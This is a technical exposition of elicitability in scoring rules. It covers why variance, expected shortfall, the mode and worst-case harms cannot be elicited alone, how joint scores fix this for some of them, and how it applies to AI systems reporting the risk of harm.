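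Brehmer (2017) works out the general case in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*. If two beliefs have the same variance but different means $m_1$ and $m_2$, mixing them with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ raises the variance by $\lambda(1-\lambda)(m_1-m_2)^2$.

The standard deviation cannot be elicited alone either. If a strictly consistent rule for it existed, a designer could elicit the variance by applying that rule to the square root of each reported variance. The impossibility also holds for real harms, which can take many values, because, as *Coherence and elicitability* points out, a statistic that is not elicitable for a small class of beliefs is not elicitable for a larger class that contains it.

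### The counterexample for expected shortfall

Two AI systems can hold different beliefs about a harm and still have the same expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases. One system is certain of a harm of 10, so its expected shortfall is 10. The other gives a 0.5% probability to a harm of 20 and a 99.5% probability to no harm. The harm is 20 in half of its worst 1% of cases and zero in the other half, so its expected shortfall is also 10.

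| Belief | Probability of 0 | Probability of 10 | Probability of 20 | Expected shortfall (worst 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 with probability 0.5%, otherwise 0 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Even mixture | 0.4975 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 12.5 |

In the mixture, a quarter of the worst 1% has a harm of 20 and the rest has a harm of 10, so the expected shortfall is 12.5. It rises because harms of 10 are now common enough to replace the harmless cases in the worst 1%. If a system expects an inspection to leave it with one of the first two beliefs, it knows that it will report 10 tomorrow, but the correct figure today is 12.5. A rule that elicits 10 from both of the original beliefs also makes 10 the best report under the mixture, so the system would understate the risk.

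In both examples the mixture has the higher value, and there is a general reason for this. Variance is the lowest expected squared error that any single guess can achieve. Expected shortfall over the worst 1% is likewise the lowest value that any choice of $x$ gives to

$$x+100\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Y-x,0)].$$

In the four-outcome example from the start, $x=100$ gives $100+100\times4.5=550$. When two beliefs are mixed, the same $x$ must be used for both, so the minimum is at least the average of their separate minimums. Variance and expected shortfall are minimum values of this kind, whereas scoring rules elicit the $x$ that achieves the minimum.

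Gneiting used a similar pair of beliefs to prove that expected shortfall is not elicitable, whatever share of worst cases it averages. He notes that the proof still works if narrow continuous distributions replace the lumps of probability. He also points out that the sum of two different quantiles is generally not elicitable, even though each quantile is. Expected shortfall combines quantiles too, since it is an average of infinitely many of them.

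Mixing also makes variance hard to audit. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 deployments and knows exactly which half will cause a harm of 0 and which half a harm of 100. It correctly reports a variance of 0 every time. An auditor who pools all the deployments with a reported variance of 0 will find a variance of 2,500 in their outcomes, so a perfect forecaster fails the audit. The same check works for means. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this example with outcomes of 0 and 1. It builds on a 2023 result about multicalibration, which requires predictions to pass such checks within many overlapping groups of cases. The result is that multicalibration is achievable for a statistic if and only if the statistic is elicitable.

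### Two tempting schemes that fail

A designer might ask for both a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, then apply the penalty $(v-(y-m)^2)^2$, which compares the reported variance with the squared distance between the outcome $y$ and the reported mean. Suppose the harm is either 0 or 100, and the system gives 100 a probability of 1%. Its belief then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99. If the system reports these, its expected penalty is about 951,000, because the squared distance is usually 1 but occasionally 9,801. If it reports a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, the penalty is always zero, because the squared distance is 2,500 for either outcome.

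The obvious flaw is that nothing penalizes a false mean. But adding a squared-error penalty for the mean, with weight $w$, doesn't remove the problem. If the system chooses the best $v$ for each $m$, its total expected penalty is

$$w\,[99+(m-1)^2]+396\,(50-m)^2,$$

which is lowest at $m=(w+19{,}800)/(w+396)$. With a weight of 1, the best report is a mean of 49.9. With a weight of 1,000, it is a mean of 14.9 and a variance of about 292, still three times the truth. No finite weight makes the true mean the best report. Close to the truth, a small shift in $m$ costs an amount proportional to the square of the shift, but the gain from the variance penalty is proportional to the shift itself.

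The corresponding scheme for expected shortfall asks for a quantile $q$ and a shortfall $e$, and applies a penalty of $(e-y)^2$ only when the harm $y$ exceeds $q$. The system can name a quantile that the harm will never exceed, such as 1,000 in the four-outcome example. It can then report any shortfall, including zero, without penalty. This is worse than the variance scheme, in which the false report at least exaggerated the risk.

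Again, adding the pinball loss for the quantile helps only partly. Suppose the system thinks all harms between 0 and 1,000 are equally likely. Its true 99% quantile is 990 and its expected shortfall is 995. If the designer adds the pinball loss to the shortfall penalty, the system minimizes its expected total penalty by reporting a quantile of about 995.4 and a shortfall of about 997.7.

### Fixing one number first

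*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) proposes a two-step procedure that avoids this interference. The first step scores the quantile with the pinball loss. The second step holds that quantile fixed, so the average harm beyond it becomes an ordinary mean that squared error can elicit. This works for continuous distributions with a finite mean, for which the average harm beyond the quantile equals expected shortfall. Variance can be elicited in the same way, with the mean elicited first.

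The paper calls such statistics conditionally elicitable. In Brehmer and Strokorb's version of the definition (*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, 2019), a statistic is conditionally elicitable if it is elicitable among all beliefs that share the same value of some other, elicitable statistic. They note that a conditionally elicitable statistic may not be elicitable on its own, and give variance as an example.

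The reporter must choose the first number without regard to the penalty in the second step. In training, a developer can ensure this by fitting the quantile, freezing it, and then fitting the average harm beyond it. But a system that plans ahead to minimize its total penalty can choose its first report to lower the second penalty. In the example with harms spread evenly up to 1,000, reporting 1,000 instead of 990 raises the expected pinball loss by 0.05 but lowers the expected penalty in the second step by 0.083.

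One solution is to use two systems. The first reports its mean for the harm, $c$. The second is given $c$ and reports the average squared difference between the harm and $c$. This average equals the second system's variance plus the square of the difference between $c$ and the second system's mean. If the two means differ by 3, the reported figure exceeds the second system's variance by 9.

### Narrowing the class of beliefs

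Conditional elicitability restricts the beliefs that a single rule has to cover. If everyone knows that the mean is 50, for example, the penalty $(v-(y-50)^2)^2$ elicits the variance. The counterexample no longer applies, because a belief that is certain of 0 or certain of 100 doesn't have a mean of 50. Brehmer makes the same point with distributions whose mean is zero, and adds that "not elicitable" always means not elicitable for some reasonably rich class of beliefs. How rich the class should be is a matter of judgment.

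Variance can also be elicited if the harm is either 0 or 100 and the system thinks 100 is no more likely than 0, because each variance then corresponds to exactly one probability of 100. A designer can convert the reported variance to that probability and apply the Brier score. Without the limit on the probability, certainty of 0 and certainty of 100 would again share a variance of 0.

The restriction may be false, and the score can then reward a wrong report. Suppose a designer assumes that harm follows an exponential distribution, a common model with a fairly thin tail. Expected shortfall over the worst 1% is then always about 5.6 times the mean, so the designer can divide the reported shortfall by 5.6 and score the result with squared error. The system in the four-outcome example, whose mean is 7.3, would get its best expected score by reporting about 41, although its true expected shortfall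 is 550. People assessing catastrophic risk are usually trying to find out the shape of the tail, which this method assumes in advance.

### Convex level sets are not always enough

A statistic can have convex level sets and still not be elicitable. The best-known example is the mode, which is the most probable value of a discrete quantity or the point of highest probability density for a continuous one. If two densities both peak at 200, any mixture of them does too, so the mode passes Osband's test. But in 2014 Heinrich proved that it is not elicitable among all densities.

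That proof used densities with a high, narrow peak that contains almost no probability, which are rare in practice. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) shows that the result holds even if every density is continuous and has only one peak. For example, one belief might spread probability almost evenly over harms between 0 and 1,000, with a slight peak at 200, while a second belief is nearly identical but peaks at 800. Under a strictly consistent rule, a report of 200 has a better expected score than a report of 800 under the first belief and a worse one under the second. As both peaks flatten, the two beliefs approach the same even spread, so the two reports must have equal expected scores under that spread.

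The two reports must also tie for an even spread over any interval that contains both 200 and 800. They must still tie when the interval is slightly longer, so both must get the same penalty for outcomes in the added slice. This argument covers outcomes below 200 and above 800, and a further step covers those in between. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on the report, so it cannot elicit anything.

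The mode cannot be elicited because it can jump from one value to another when the belief barely changes. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler cite a 2014 theorem by Steinwart and colleagues that convex level sets are sufficient for a statistic to be elicitable under weak conditions, including that the statistic changes continuously with the belief.

Jumps can also cause trouble for simple risk labels. Suppose a system must call a deployment "acceptable" if the probability of disaster is below 1%, and "unacceptable" otherwise. As the probability rises from 0 to 2%, the difference between the two labels' expected penalties changes linearly, from favoring "acceptable" to favoring "unacceptable". At some probability the difference is zero, so the labels tie even though only one is correct. Brehmer and Strokorb use this argument to prove that a statistic is not elicitable if mixing two beliefs with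 different values always gives one of those two values. The problem is minor for labels, because a designer can accept either label at exactly 1% and choose penalties that tie there. There is no such easy fix for the mode of a continuous quantity.

When the possible outcomes are discrete, a penalty of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one elicits the mode, again if any of several tied values counts as correct. In the four-outcome example the mode is 0, which gives no information about the risk. For a continuous quantity, a designer might count a guess as right if it is within a small distance of the outcome. The best guess is then the midpoint of the most probable interval twice that distance wide, which can be close to the mode. However, Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, describe a simulation by Heinrich in which this worked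 badly. The distribution had two peaks, and for each of six distances from 0.5 down to 0.001, the estimate was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials.

Dearborn and Frongillo also prove that, under a mild regularity condition, the mode cannot be computed from any finite list of elicitable numbers. Variance can be computed from two, the mean of $Y$ and the mean of $Y^2$. Yet the mode passes Osband's test and variance fails it, so the test is a poor guide to how hard a statistic is to obtain.

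### Obtaining these statistics in other ways

The impossibility results apply when the system reports only the variance or only the expected shortfall, and the score depends on that number and one outcome. Both statistics are still meaningful, and people can estimate them from data or simulations. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* points out that with 100,000 simulated outcomes, the estimate of expected shortfall over the worst 1% uses 1,000 of them, while the estimate of the 99% quantile depends on a few outcomes near the 99,000th.

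People can also compute both statistics from a report of the whole predictive distribution. A less demanding option for expected shortfall, from the same paper, is to ask for four quantiles, here at 99%, 99.25%, 99.5% and 99.75%, score each with the pinball loss, and average the four reported values. This average tends to be too low, because each quantile is the smallest harm in the quarter of the tail that it represents. In the four-outcome example, the quantiles are 100, 100, 100 and 1,000 (taking the lowest value where there is a choice), so the average is 325 rather than 550. Using more quantiles reduces the error.

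A score can elicit the variance directly if it uses two independent outcomes from the same distribution, as *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) notes. Half the squared difference between the outcomes equals the variance on average. This method can't be used for a deployment that happens only once, because there is no second outcome.

Gneiting concluded from his result that it was unclear how to assess and compare forecasts of expected shortfall. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* cites a reply by Acerbi and Székely, who argue that elicitability matters for comparing forecasting methods but not for checking one method against outcomes. This distinction has played a part in a dispute over bank regulation. Forecasts of expected shortfall can also be compared if forecasters report its quantile as well, since Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*,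 found strictly consistent scores for the two together.

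## Reporting statistics together: mean with variance, quantile with expected shortfall

A designer can elicit the variance by also asking for the mean, and expected shortfall by also asking for the quantile at the same level. The same construction works for both pairs because variance and expected shortfall are each the lowest expected loss that any forecast of the paired statistic can achieve. Ordinary scoring rules elicit only the forecast that achieves this minimum, while the joint score also elicits the minimum's value.

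### One penalty for both pairs

Let $L(x,y)$ be the loss for a forecast $x$ when the harm is $y$. For the mean, $L$ is the squared error $(y-x)^2$. For the quantile at level $\alpha$, it is

$$L(x,y)=x+\frac{\max(y-x,\,0)}{1-\alpha},$$

which equals the harm $y$ plus the pinball loss divided by $1-\alpha$. The forecast has no effect on the harm, so the best forecast is still the quantile.

Along with $x$, the system reports a positive number $e$, its figure for the lowest expected loss. The penalty is

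$$S(x,e,y)=\ln e+\frac{L(x,y)}{e}-1.$$

To see why the truth is the best report, suppose the system expects an average loss of $m$ from the forecast $x$. Its expected penalty is then $\ln e+m/e-1$. This is the height at $m$ of the line that touches the logarithm's curve at $e$. The logarithm is concave, so its tangents lie above it everywhere except at the point of contact:

$$\ln e+\frac{m}{e}-1\;\ge\;\ln m,\qquad\text{with equality only if } e=m.$$

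For any $x$, the best choice of $e$ is therefore $m$, which makes the expected penalty $\ln m$. Since the logarithm is increasing, the system should choose the $x$ that minimizes $m$. That $x$ is the mean or the quantile, and $m$ is then the variance or the expected shortfall.

This scheme never rewards a false mean or quantile, unlike the schemes that add two separate penalties. This is because $x$ affects the penalty only through $L$, and a lower average loss is always better for the system. If the system believes, as in the earlier example, that the harm is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise 0, falsely reporting a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500 now has an expected penalty of 7.82, compared with 4.60 for reporting the true mean of 1 and variance of 99.

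With squared error as $L$, the joint score is a loss that machine learning developers already use to train models that output a mean and a variance. The negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution with mean $x$ and variance $e$ is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)+\tfrac12\ln e+\frac{(y-x)^2}{2e}.$$

Doubling this and subtracting a constant gives the penalty above. The proof does not assume that the belief is normal, so the loss elicits the mean and variance of any belief with a finite, positive variance, including the very lopsided one in the running example.

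The variance has to be positive because a system that is certain of the outcome could lower its penalty without limit by reporting an $e$ ever closer to zero. The same happens with expected shortfall if the system is certain of no harm. Replacing $\ln e$ with $\ln(1+e)$, and using its tangents instead, solves the problem:

$$\ln(1+e)+\frac{L(x,y)-e}{1+e}.$$

Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, prove a general version in which any strictly increasing, strictly concave function $H$ can replace the logarithm, and the penalty becomes $H(e)+H'(e)\,(L(x,y)-e)$. They credit Brehmer with independently finding a similar result, and trace an earlier form to Peter Grünwald's work on choosing models by how well they compress data.

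The loss $L$ can also be almost anything. For example, if $L$ is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the joint score elicits the most probable outcome and the probability that this guess is wrong. In the running example, these are a harm of 0 and a probability of 0.10.

### The running example at the 99% level

At the 99% level, the loss is $x+100\max(y-x,0)$. The true quantile is 100 and the true expected shortfall is 550.

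| Reported quantile | Reported shortfall | Average of L | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 550 | 550 | **6.31** |
| 100 | 100 | 550 | 9.11 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 550 | 6.46 |
| 10 | 550 | 640 | 6.47 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 |

The last row shows that the system can no longer avoid the penalty by naming a quantile that the harm will never exceed. Naming 1,000 raises the average loss to 1,000, and the expected penalty is then at least 6.91, whatever shortfall the system reports.

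If the quantile is right, the expected penalty added by a wrong shortfall depends only on the ratio of the reported shortfall to the true one. Reporting half the true shortfall adds 0.31 and reporting double adds 0.19, while reporting a tenth adds 6.7 and reporting ten times adds 1.4. The penalty is therefore larger for understating the shortfall than for overstating it by the same factor, which is probably appropriate for catastrophic risk. Changing the unit from millions of dollars to dollars adds the same constant to every penalty, so it cannot change a ranking.

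The score is still noisy. Suppose a second system understates the probability of the largest harm tenfold, at 0.0005 instead of 0.005, and adds the difference to the probability of "no harm". Its quantile is still 100, but its expected shortfall is only 145. Its expected penalty is 7.77, which is 1.46 higher than the truthful system's. Yet it scores better than the truthful system in every deployment without a harm of 1,000. After 100 deployments it is ahead with a probability of about 61%, the chance that no such harm has occurred. After 1,000 deployments the truthful system is ahead with a probability of about 96%.

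### Which scores work for a quantile and its shortfall

Mean and variance are easy to elicit together because squared error can elicit the averages of $Y$ and $Y^2$, which determine both. A quantile and its expected shortfall can't be translated into two numbers that can be elicited separately. In 2015 Frongillo and Kash conjectured that a pair containing a non-elicitable statistic could be elicitable only through such a translation. Fissler and Ziegel refuted this by showing that a quantile and its expected shortfall can be elicited together.

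Their theorem also describes the scores that work. Write $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ for 1 if the harm is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. Apart from terms that depend only on the outcome, the scores have the form

$$\big(\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}-\alpha\big)\big(g(x)-g(y)\big)+H(e)+H'(e)\big(L(x,y)-e\big).$$

The first product is the pinball loss, with harms rescaled by a function $g$. The rest is the joint penalty. Such a score is strictly consistent for the pair, among beliefs with a finite mean and a unique quantile at level $\alpha$, if $H$ is strictly concave and

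$$g(x)+\frac{x\,H'(e)}{1-\alpha}$$

is strictly increasing in $x$ for every possible $e$. Under further smoothness conditions, and for a rich enough class of beliefs, every strictly consistent score has this form.

The condition on $g$ and $H$ ensures that the system never gains by reporting a false quantile. If $g$ is constant, $H$ must be increasing, as the logarithm is. If $H$ is decreasing somewhere, a higher loss $L$ would benefit the system there, so the extra pinball loss must outweigh that gain.

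An earlier score, proposed by Acerbi and Székely, contains a constant $W$ that the designer chooses in advance. It works only for beliefs whose expected shortfall is less than $W$ times the quantile. In the running example, the expected shortfall is 5.5 times the quantile, so with a smaller $W$ the system does better by reporting a quantile above 100. To choose $W$ safely, the designer must already know a limit on how heavy the tail can be, whereas the logarithmic score requires no such limit.

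Fissler and Ziegel also found that no valid score for this pair is the sum of one score for the quantile and another for the shortfall. A proposition in Osband's 1985 work had implied the opposite. A designer therefore can't repair the additive schemes by adjusting their weights.

In the example, the 90% quantile is not unique, but every valid quantile gives the same average loss, so the system must still report the true expected shortfall of 73.

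#### Weighted averages of shortfalls

A regulator may not want to rely on a single level. Fissler and Ziegel extend their result to weighted averages of expected shortfalls at several levels. The system reports the quantile at each level and the weighted average, but not the individual expected shortfalls.

In the example, expected shortfall is 136 over the worst 5% of cases and 550 over the worst 1%, which gives a simple average of 343. To elicit this average, the designer averages the two losses $L$, one for each level, and uses the result in the joint penalty. The best report is then 10 for the 95% quantile, 100 for the 99% quantile and 343 for the average expected shortfall.

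### Other descriptions of the worst cases

People might want a statistic of the worst cases other than their mean. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, treat the worst share of cases as a separate distribution. In the running example, the worst 1% of cases has a mean of 550 and a 90% expectile of 910. The expectile is higher because it gives more weight to the larger harm.

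Let $R(e,y)$ be a strictly consistent score for the chosen statistic, which would elicit it from an ordinary distribution. Their joint score for the quantile $x$ and the tail statistic $e$ can be written as

$$R\big(e,\max(y,x)\big)-\alpha\,R(e,x).$$

The score treats every harm below the reported quantile as equal to that quantile, then subtracts $\alpha$ times the quantile. When the reported quantile is the true one, the subtraction cancels the average contribution of the harms below it, leaving only the worst cases. The best $e$ is then the expected shortfall.

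This requires $R(e,y)$ to rise with the harm $y$ for every $e$, since otherwise the system could gain by misreporting the quantile. A designer can often meet the requirement by adding a term that depends only on the outcome, which doesn't change which $e$ is best. No added term is large enough for squared error if reports can be arbitrarily high, because its slope in $y$, $2(y-e)$, has no lower limit. A score built from $y^2/(1+|y|)$ avoids this problem because its slopes are bounded, and it also elicits means when the variance is infinite. Fissler and colleagues use this score to prove that the tail expectile and the quantile are jointly elicitable for every belief with a finite mean.

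Adding a quantile does not make every measure of tail risk elicitable. CoVaR, which measures risk that spreads between banks, is a quantile of one bank's loss given that another bank's loss is at or above its own quantile. A similar question about AI is how bad one deployment could get if another has already gone badly. Fissler and colleagues report that CoVaR is generally not elicitable together with the other bank's quantile, although the pair passes the convexity test. Their construction needs a single outcome to define both the tail and the harm within it, but CoVaR uses one bank's loss to define the tail and another's to measure the harm.

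### How many numbers a statistic needs

A statistic's elicitation complexity is the smallest number of reported values needed to compute the statistic, given that some score elicits those values together. The variance has an elicitation complexity of at most two. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham proposed a version of this measure in 2008, and Frongillo and Kash generalized it.

#### Why the definition needs a restriction

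Without some restriction, the complexity of every statistic would be one. A single real number has infinitely many digits, so it can encode a whole distribution. For example, the digits of the probabilities 0.25 and 0.71 can be interleaved to give 0.2751. Frongillo and Kash point out that the same idea works for infinitely many probabilities. The designer decodes the number, scores the resulting distribution with a strictly proper rule and computes any statistic from it. This satisfies the bare definition but defeats its purpose, since the one number still reports the whole distribution.

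Researchers have ruled out such codes in different ways. Lambert and his coauthors used a strict rule that each reported number must be elicitable by itself. Under that rule, eliciting the probability of the most probable answer to a question with 1,000 possible answers takes 999 reported numbers. Under Frongillo and Kash's approach, it takes only two, the most probable answer and its probability.

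For quantities such as harm, Frongillo and Kash instead require the report to be identifiable. A report of $k$ numbers is identifiable if there are $k$ formulas, computed from the report and the outcome, whose averages are all zero exactly when the report is true. For a mean the formula is $y-x$. For a quantile with its expected shortfall, the two formulas are

$$\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}-\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(x,y)-e.$$

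Under suitable conditions, the slopes of a smooth loss provide such formulas, because they average to zero at the minimum. A coded distribution fails the test, since one equation cannot determine a thousand probabilities. The 99% quantile in the running example also fails, because the probability of a harm of at most 10 is 0.98 and that of a harm of at most 100 is 0.995, so no threshold has a probability of exactly 0.99. The joint score still works in that example, but the complexity results for quantiles apply to smoother beliefs.

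#### What is known for common statistics

With this restriction, Frongillo and Kash prove that variance and expected shortfall each have a complexity of exactly two, for rich enough classes of beliefs. A weighted average of shortfalls at $k$ levels below 100% needs $k+1$ numbers, so Fissler and Ziegel's method uses as few numbers as possible. Some statistics need infinitely many numbers, but if harm can take only $n$ values, $n-1$ probabilities are always enough.

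Part of their proof implies that anyone who elicits an expected shortfall from a single outcome must also collect enough information to work out the quantile. Suppose an elicitable list of numbers determined the expected shortfall but not the quantile. Two beliefs could then share the same list, and so the same shortfall, but have different quantiles. An even mixture of the two would also have that list, because elicitable lists have convex level sets. But mixing beliefs with equal shortfalls and different quantiles raises the shortfall, so the list could not have determined it. For the same reason, nobody can elicit a variance from a single outcome without learning the mean.

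#### Skewness, kurtosis and higher moments

The $n$th central moment is the average of $(Y-\text{mean})^n$, so the variance is the second central moment. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is the third central moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance, and it is high when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the spread. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The running example has a skewness of about 13 and a kurtosis of about 186.

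The averages of $Y$, $Y^2$ and so on up to $Y^n$ determine the $n$th central moment, so $n$ reported numbers are enough. Frongillo and Kash conjectured in 2015 that fewer would not be enough, and the question was still open in 2024. Jia (2026) proved in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation* that the $n$th central moment needs exactly $n$ numbers. Skewness therefore needs three numbers, and kurtosis needs four.

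Two equations are enough to check a reported mean $x$ and fourth central moment $e$. The averages of $y-x$ and $(y-x)^4-e$ must both be zero. Surprisingly, no score that uses a single outcome can make those two numbers the system's unique best report. For higher moments, the gap between checking and eliciting grows without limit.

Jia assumes that the report is identifiable and that the truth is its only best value, but doesn't require the loss or the report to change smoothly with the belief. The beliefs must also be varied enough. If the harm has finitely many possible values, the theorem requires at least $n+1$ values. The running example has only four, so three probabilities determine the whole belief, including its kurtosis. The bound also holds without identifiability if the loss and the best report are smooth, or if the loss is piecewise polynomial. Lambert and his coauthors had found,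 under their own restriction, that skewness needs three numbers and kurtosis needs three or four, and they conjectured that kurtosis needs four. Jia does not claim to settle their version completely.

One of the four numbers, the average of $Y^4$, is very hard to check. In the running example, more than 99.9% of it comes from the harm of 1,000. Expected shortfall needs only two numbers and is usually a more practical way to ask about the tail.

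### Rankings and errors that spill over

Valid joint scores, like proper scores for whole distributions, can disagree about which of two imperfect reports is better. In the running example, one system reports the right quantile but exaggerates the shortfall, (100, 1,000), and another reports the wrong quantile but the right shortfall, (10, 550). Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the system with the right quantile does slightly better, with 6.46 against 6.47.

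Now let $H(e)=-1/e$, which is also increasing and concave. The penalty becomes $L/e^2-2/e$. Multiplied by 1,000, its expected value is −1.82 for the true pair, −1.52 for the system with the right shortfall and −1.45 for the system with the right quantile. The true pair still has the lowest expected penalty, but the ranking of the two imperfect systems is reversed, because the two scores give different weights to errors in the quantile relative to errors in the shortfall. An evaluator who compares AI systems should therefore choose the score before seeing the results and have a reason for the choice.

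The logarithmic ranking is also awkward for an evaluator who wants only the shortfall. The system with the exact shortfall ranked below one that overstated it by more than 80%, because the score also depends on the quantile, which the evaluator may have requested only to make the score work.

A wrong quantile also changes which shortfall scores best. If a system reports a quantile of 10, its best shortfall is 640 instead of 550. The best shortfall always moves upwards, because any wrong quantile raises the average loss. Fissler and colleagues show that moving the reported quantile further from the truth in the same direction always raises the expected penalty, whether the reported shortfall stays fixed or the system chooses the best one for each quantile.

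Designers can avoid the interaction by fixing $x$ themselves. The average of $L(x,Y)$ is then an ordinary mean, which a single reported number can reveal. This mean is an upper bound on the expected shortfall for any $x$, though a badly chosen $x$ makes the bound loose. With $x$ fixed at 200, the system in the example would report 600, which is fairly close to the expected shortfall of 550.

When a model is trained to report the mean and variance together, an error in one can affect how it learns the other. The slope of the normal-likelihood loss with respect to the mean is $-2(y-x)/e$, so a large reported variance shrinks the correction for a wrong mean. The incentive to report the correct mean is also weak in the running example. Reporting a mean of 0 instead of 7.3, with the variance adjusted to 5,158, raises the expected penalty by only 0.01.

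### Training a system to estimate its own tail risk

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) uses a joint score to train an AI trading agent. The agent has sold an option whose value depends on a basket of assets, and it trades those assets daily for a year to offset its possible losses. It is trained to keep expected shortfall low at each step, counting both the next cost and the risk that remains after it.

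One part of the agent chooses trades and another estimates their risk. For each time step, the risk estimator has one neural network that outputs the quantile and another that outputs the nonnegative amount by which expected shortfall exceeds it. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a joint score of the kind above. Without such a score, estimating the risk would require simulating many possible next days from every situation, and then many further days from each of those.

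The choice of $H$ affected the estimates in practice, although every version considered has the same best report in theory. When the training data contained enough extreme losses, the logarithm and certain fractional powers gave the estimates closest to a benchmark from nested simulation. At very extreme levels, where few losses fall in the tail, scores whose slopes level off could be more accurate and more stable.

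Zhang and Godin also examined the shape of the expected score near its minimum. For smooth distributions, a small error in the quantile barely changes the best shortfall estimate, so the interaction between the two estimates matters mainly when the errors are large. Under the logarithmic score, however, the curvature in the direction of the shortfall $e$ is $1/e^2$, which is tiny when $e$ is large. They therefore shift the risk estimates by a constant during training, to a range where the score curves more sharply. Shifting every loss by a constant moves expected shortfall by the same amount, so it doesn't change which trades are best. In their tests, training without the shift was unstable or diverged.

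## Worst cases and the far tail: what no finite report can elicit

Expected shortfall becomes elicitable when the system reports one extra number. Under mild conditions, no finite list of extra numbers does the same for the largest possible harm or for the tail index, which describes how fast probability falls as harm grows. For many heavy-tailed quantities, the probability of exceeding $y$ eventually falls in proportion to $y^{-1/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the tail index. (Some papers use the name for $1/\gamma$.) Doubling the harm then divides the probability by 16 if $\gamma$ is 1/4, but by only 4 if $\gamma$ is 1/2. The variance is infinite in the second case.

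### The more extreme belief decides

If one belief has a worst case of 1,000 and another has a worst case of 100,000, every mixture of them has a worst case of 100,000, however little weight the second belief gets. Brehmer and Strokorb call a statistic a max-functional if it always behaves this way:

$$T\big(wF+(1-w)G\big)=\max\big(T(F),\,T(G)\big)\quad\text{for } 0<w<1.$$

The tail index is also a max-functional, because the slower-falling tail in a mixture eventually dominates. Suppose harms start at 1, and the system gives weight one in a million to a tail that falls like $y^{-2}$ and the rest to one that falls like $y^{-4}$. The heavier tail contributes more than the lighter one only for harms above 1,000, which have a total probability of about two in a trillion. Yet the tail index of the mixture is 1/2, as if the lighter tail were absent. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that any number that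 ranks beliefs purely by the heaviness of their tails is a max-functional.

Max-functionals pass Osband's convexity test, since mixing two beliefs with the same worst case leaves it unchanged. They fail because of ties, like the risk labels discussed earlier. Let $G$ be the four-outcome belief, whose worst case is 1,000, and let $F$ be certainty of a harm of 100,000. If a score elicits the worst case, reporting 1,000 must beat reporting 100,000 by some amount $b$ under $G$, and must lose by some amount $a$ under $F$. Under a mixture with weight $w$ on $F$, the expected advantage of reporting 100,000 is

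$$wa-(1-w)b.$$

This is zero at $w=b/(a+b)$ and negative for every smaller weight, although the true worst case is still 100,000. The system therefore does better by leaving out the catastrophe whenever it considers it unlikely enough. A designer can set $a$ to a million times $b$, which lowers the break-even probability to about one in a million, but the score still fails for smaller probabilities.

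### Why more numbers do not help

Suppose $k$ reported numbers were enough to work out the worst case. Brehmer and Strokorb assume that each number is elicitable by itself, that the numbers change continuously as beliefs are mixed, and that the possible reports fill some $k$-dimensional region. If we mix two beliefs that agree on all the numbers but one, the shared numbers stay fixed, because each has convex level sets. As the proportions of the mixture vary, the remaining number passes through every value in between, but the worst case is always the larger of the two beliefs' worst cases. So the worst case cannot depend on that number or, by the same argument, on any of the others, at least away from the edge of the region.

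An exception arises if the statistic has a highest possible value that some beliefs reach. In the running example, harm cannot exceed 1,000, and three probabilities reveal the worst case. But the worst case is 1,000 whenever a harm of 1,000 has positive probability, so a lower worst case requires reporting that probability as exactly zero. The exception disappears if the set of possible reports has no edge.

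Eliciting another statistic first doesn't help either. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that when no finite list of statistics is enough to elicit a max-functional, it is neither conditionally elicitable given a finite list nor jointly elicitable with one.

### Asking for the whole distribution

With a strictly proper score for the whole distribution, reporting the true belief is still the only way to maximize the expected score, and anyone can read the worst case from that report. However, the incentive to get the far tail right can be arbitrarily small.

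Write $\bar S(P,Q)$ for the expected penalty of reporting $P$ when the belief is $Q$. If the system believes $G$ but reports the mixture $H=wF+(1-w)G$, Brehmer and Strokorb show that

$$\bar S(H,G)-\bar S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{w}{1-w}\Big[\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\Big].$$

The expected penalty under the mixture $H$ is the weighted average of the expected penalties under $G$ and $F$, so $(1-w)\bar S(H,G)=\bar S(H,H)-w\bar S(H,F)$. Under a proper score, $\bar S(H,H)$ is at most $\bar S(G,H)$, and $\bar S(H,F)$ is at least $\bar S(F,F)$. Applying these two inequalities gives the bound. The bracket is the extra expected penalty for reporting $G$ when the belief is $F$, which doesn't depend on $w$.

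Suppose the system believes the $y^{-4}$ tail but reports a mixture that gives the $y^{-2}$ tail a weight of $w = 10^{-6}$. Under the CRPS the bracket is about 0.076, so the false report adds at most 0.000000076 to an expected penalty of 0.19. The actual increase is about a million times smaller than this bound, because under the CRPS it is proportional to $w^2$. Yet the reported tail index is twice the true one, and the reported variance is infinite.

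The log score penalizes false zeros, but it has a similar weakness. If the system holds the four-outcome belief but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 100,000 to its report, its expected penalty rises by only 0.000001. If a system really believes in that chance but reports it as one in a trillion, its expected penalty rises by about 0.000013. The report then gives the correct worst case, but with a probability that is a million times too low.

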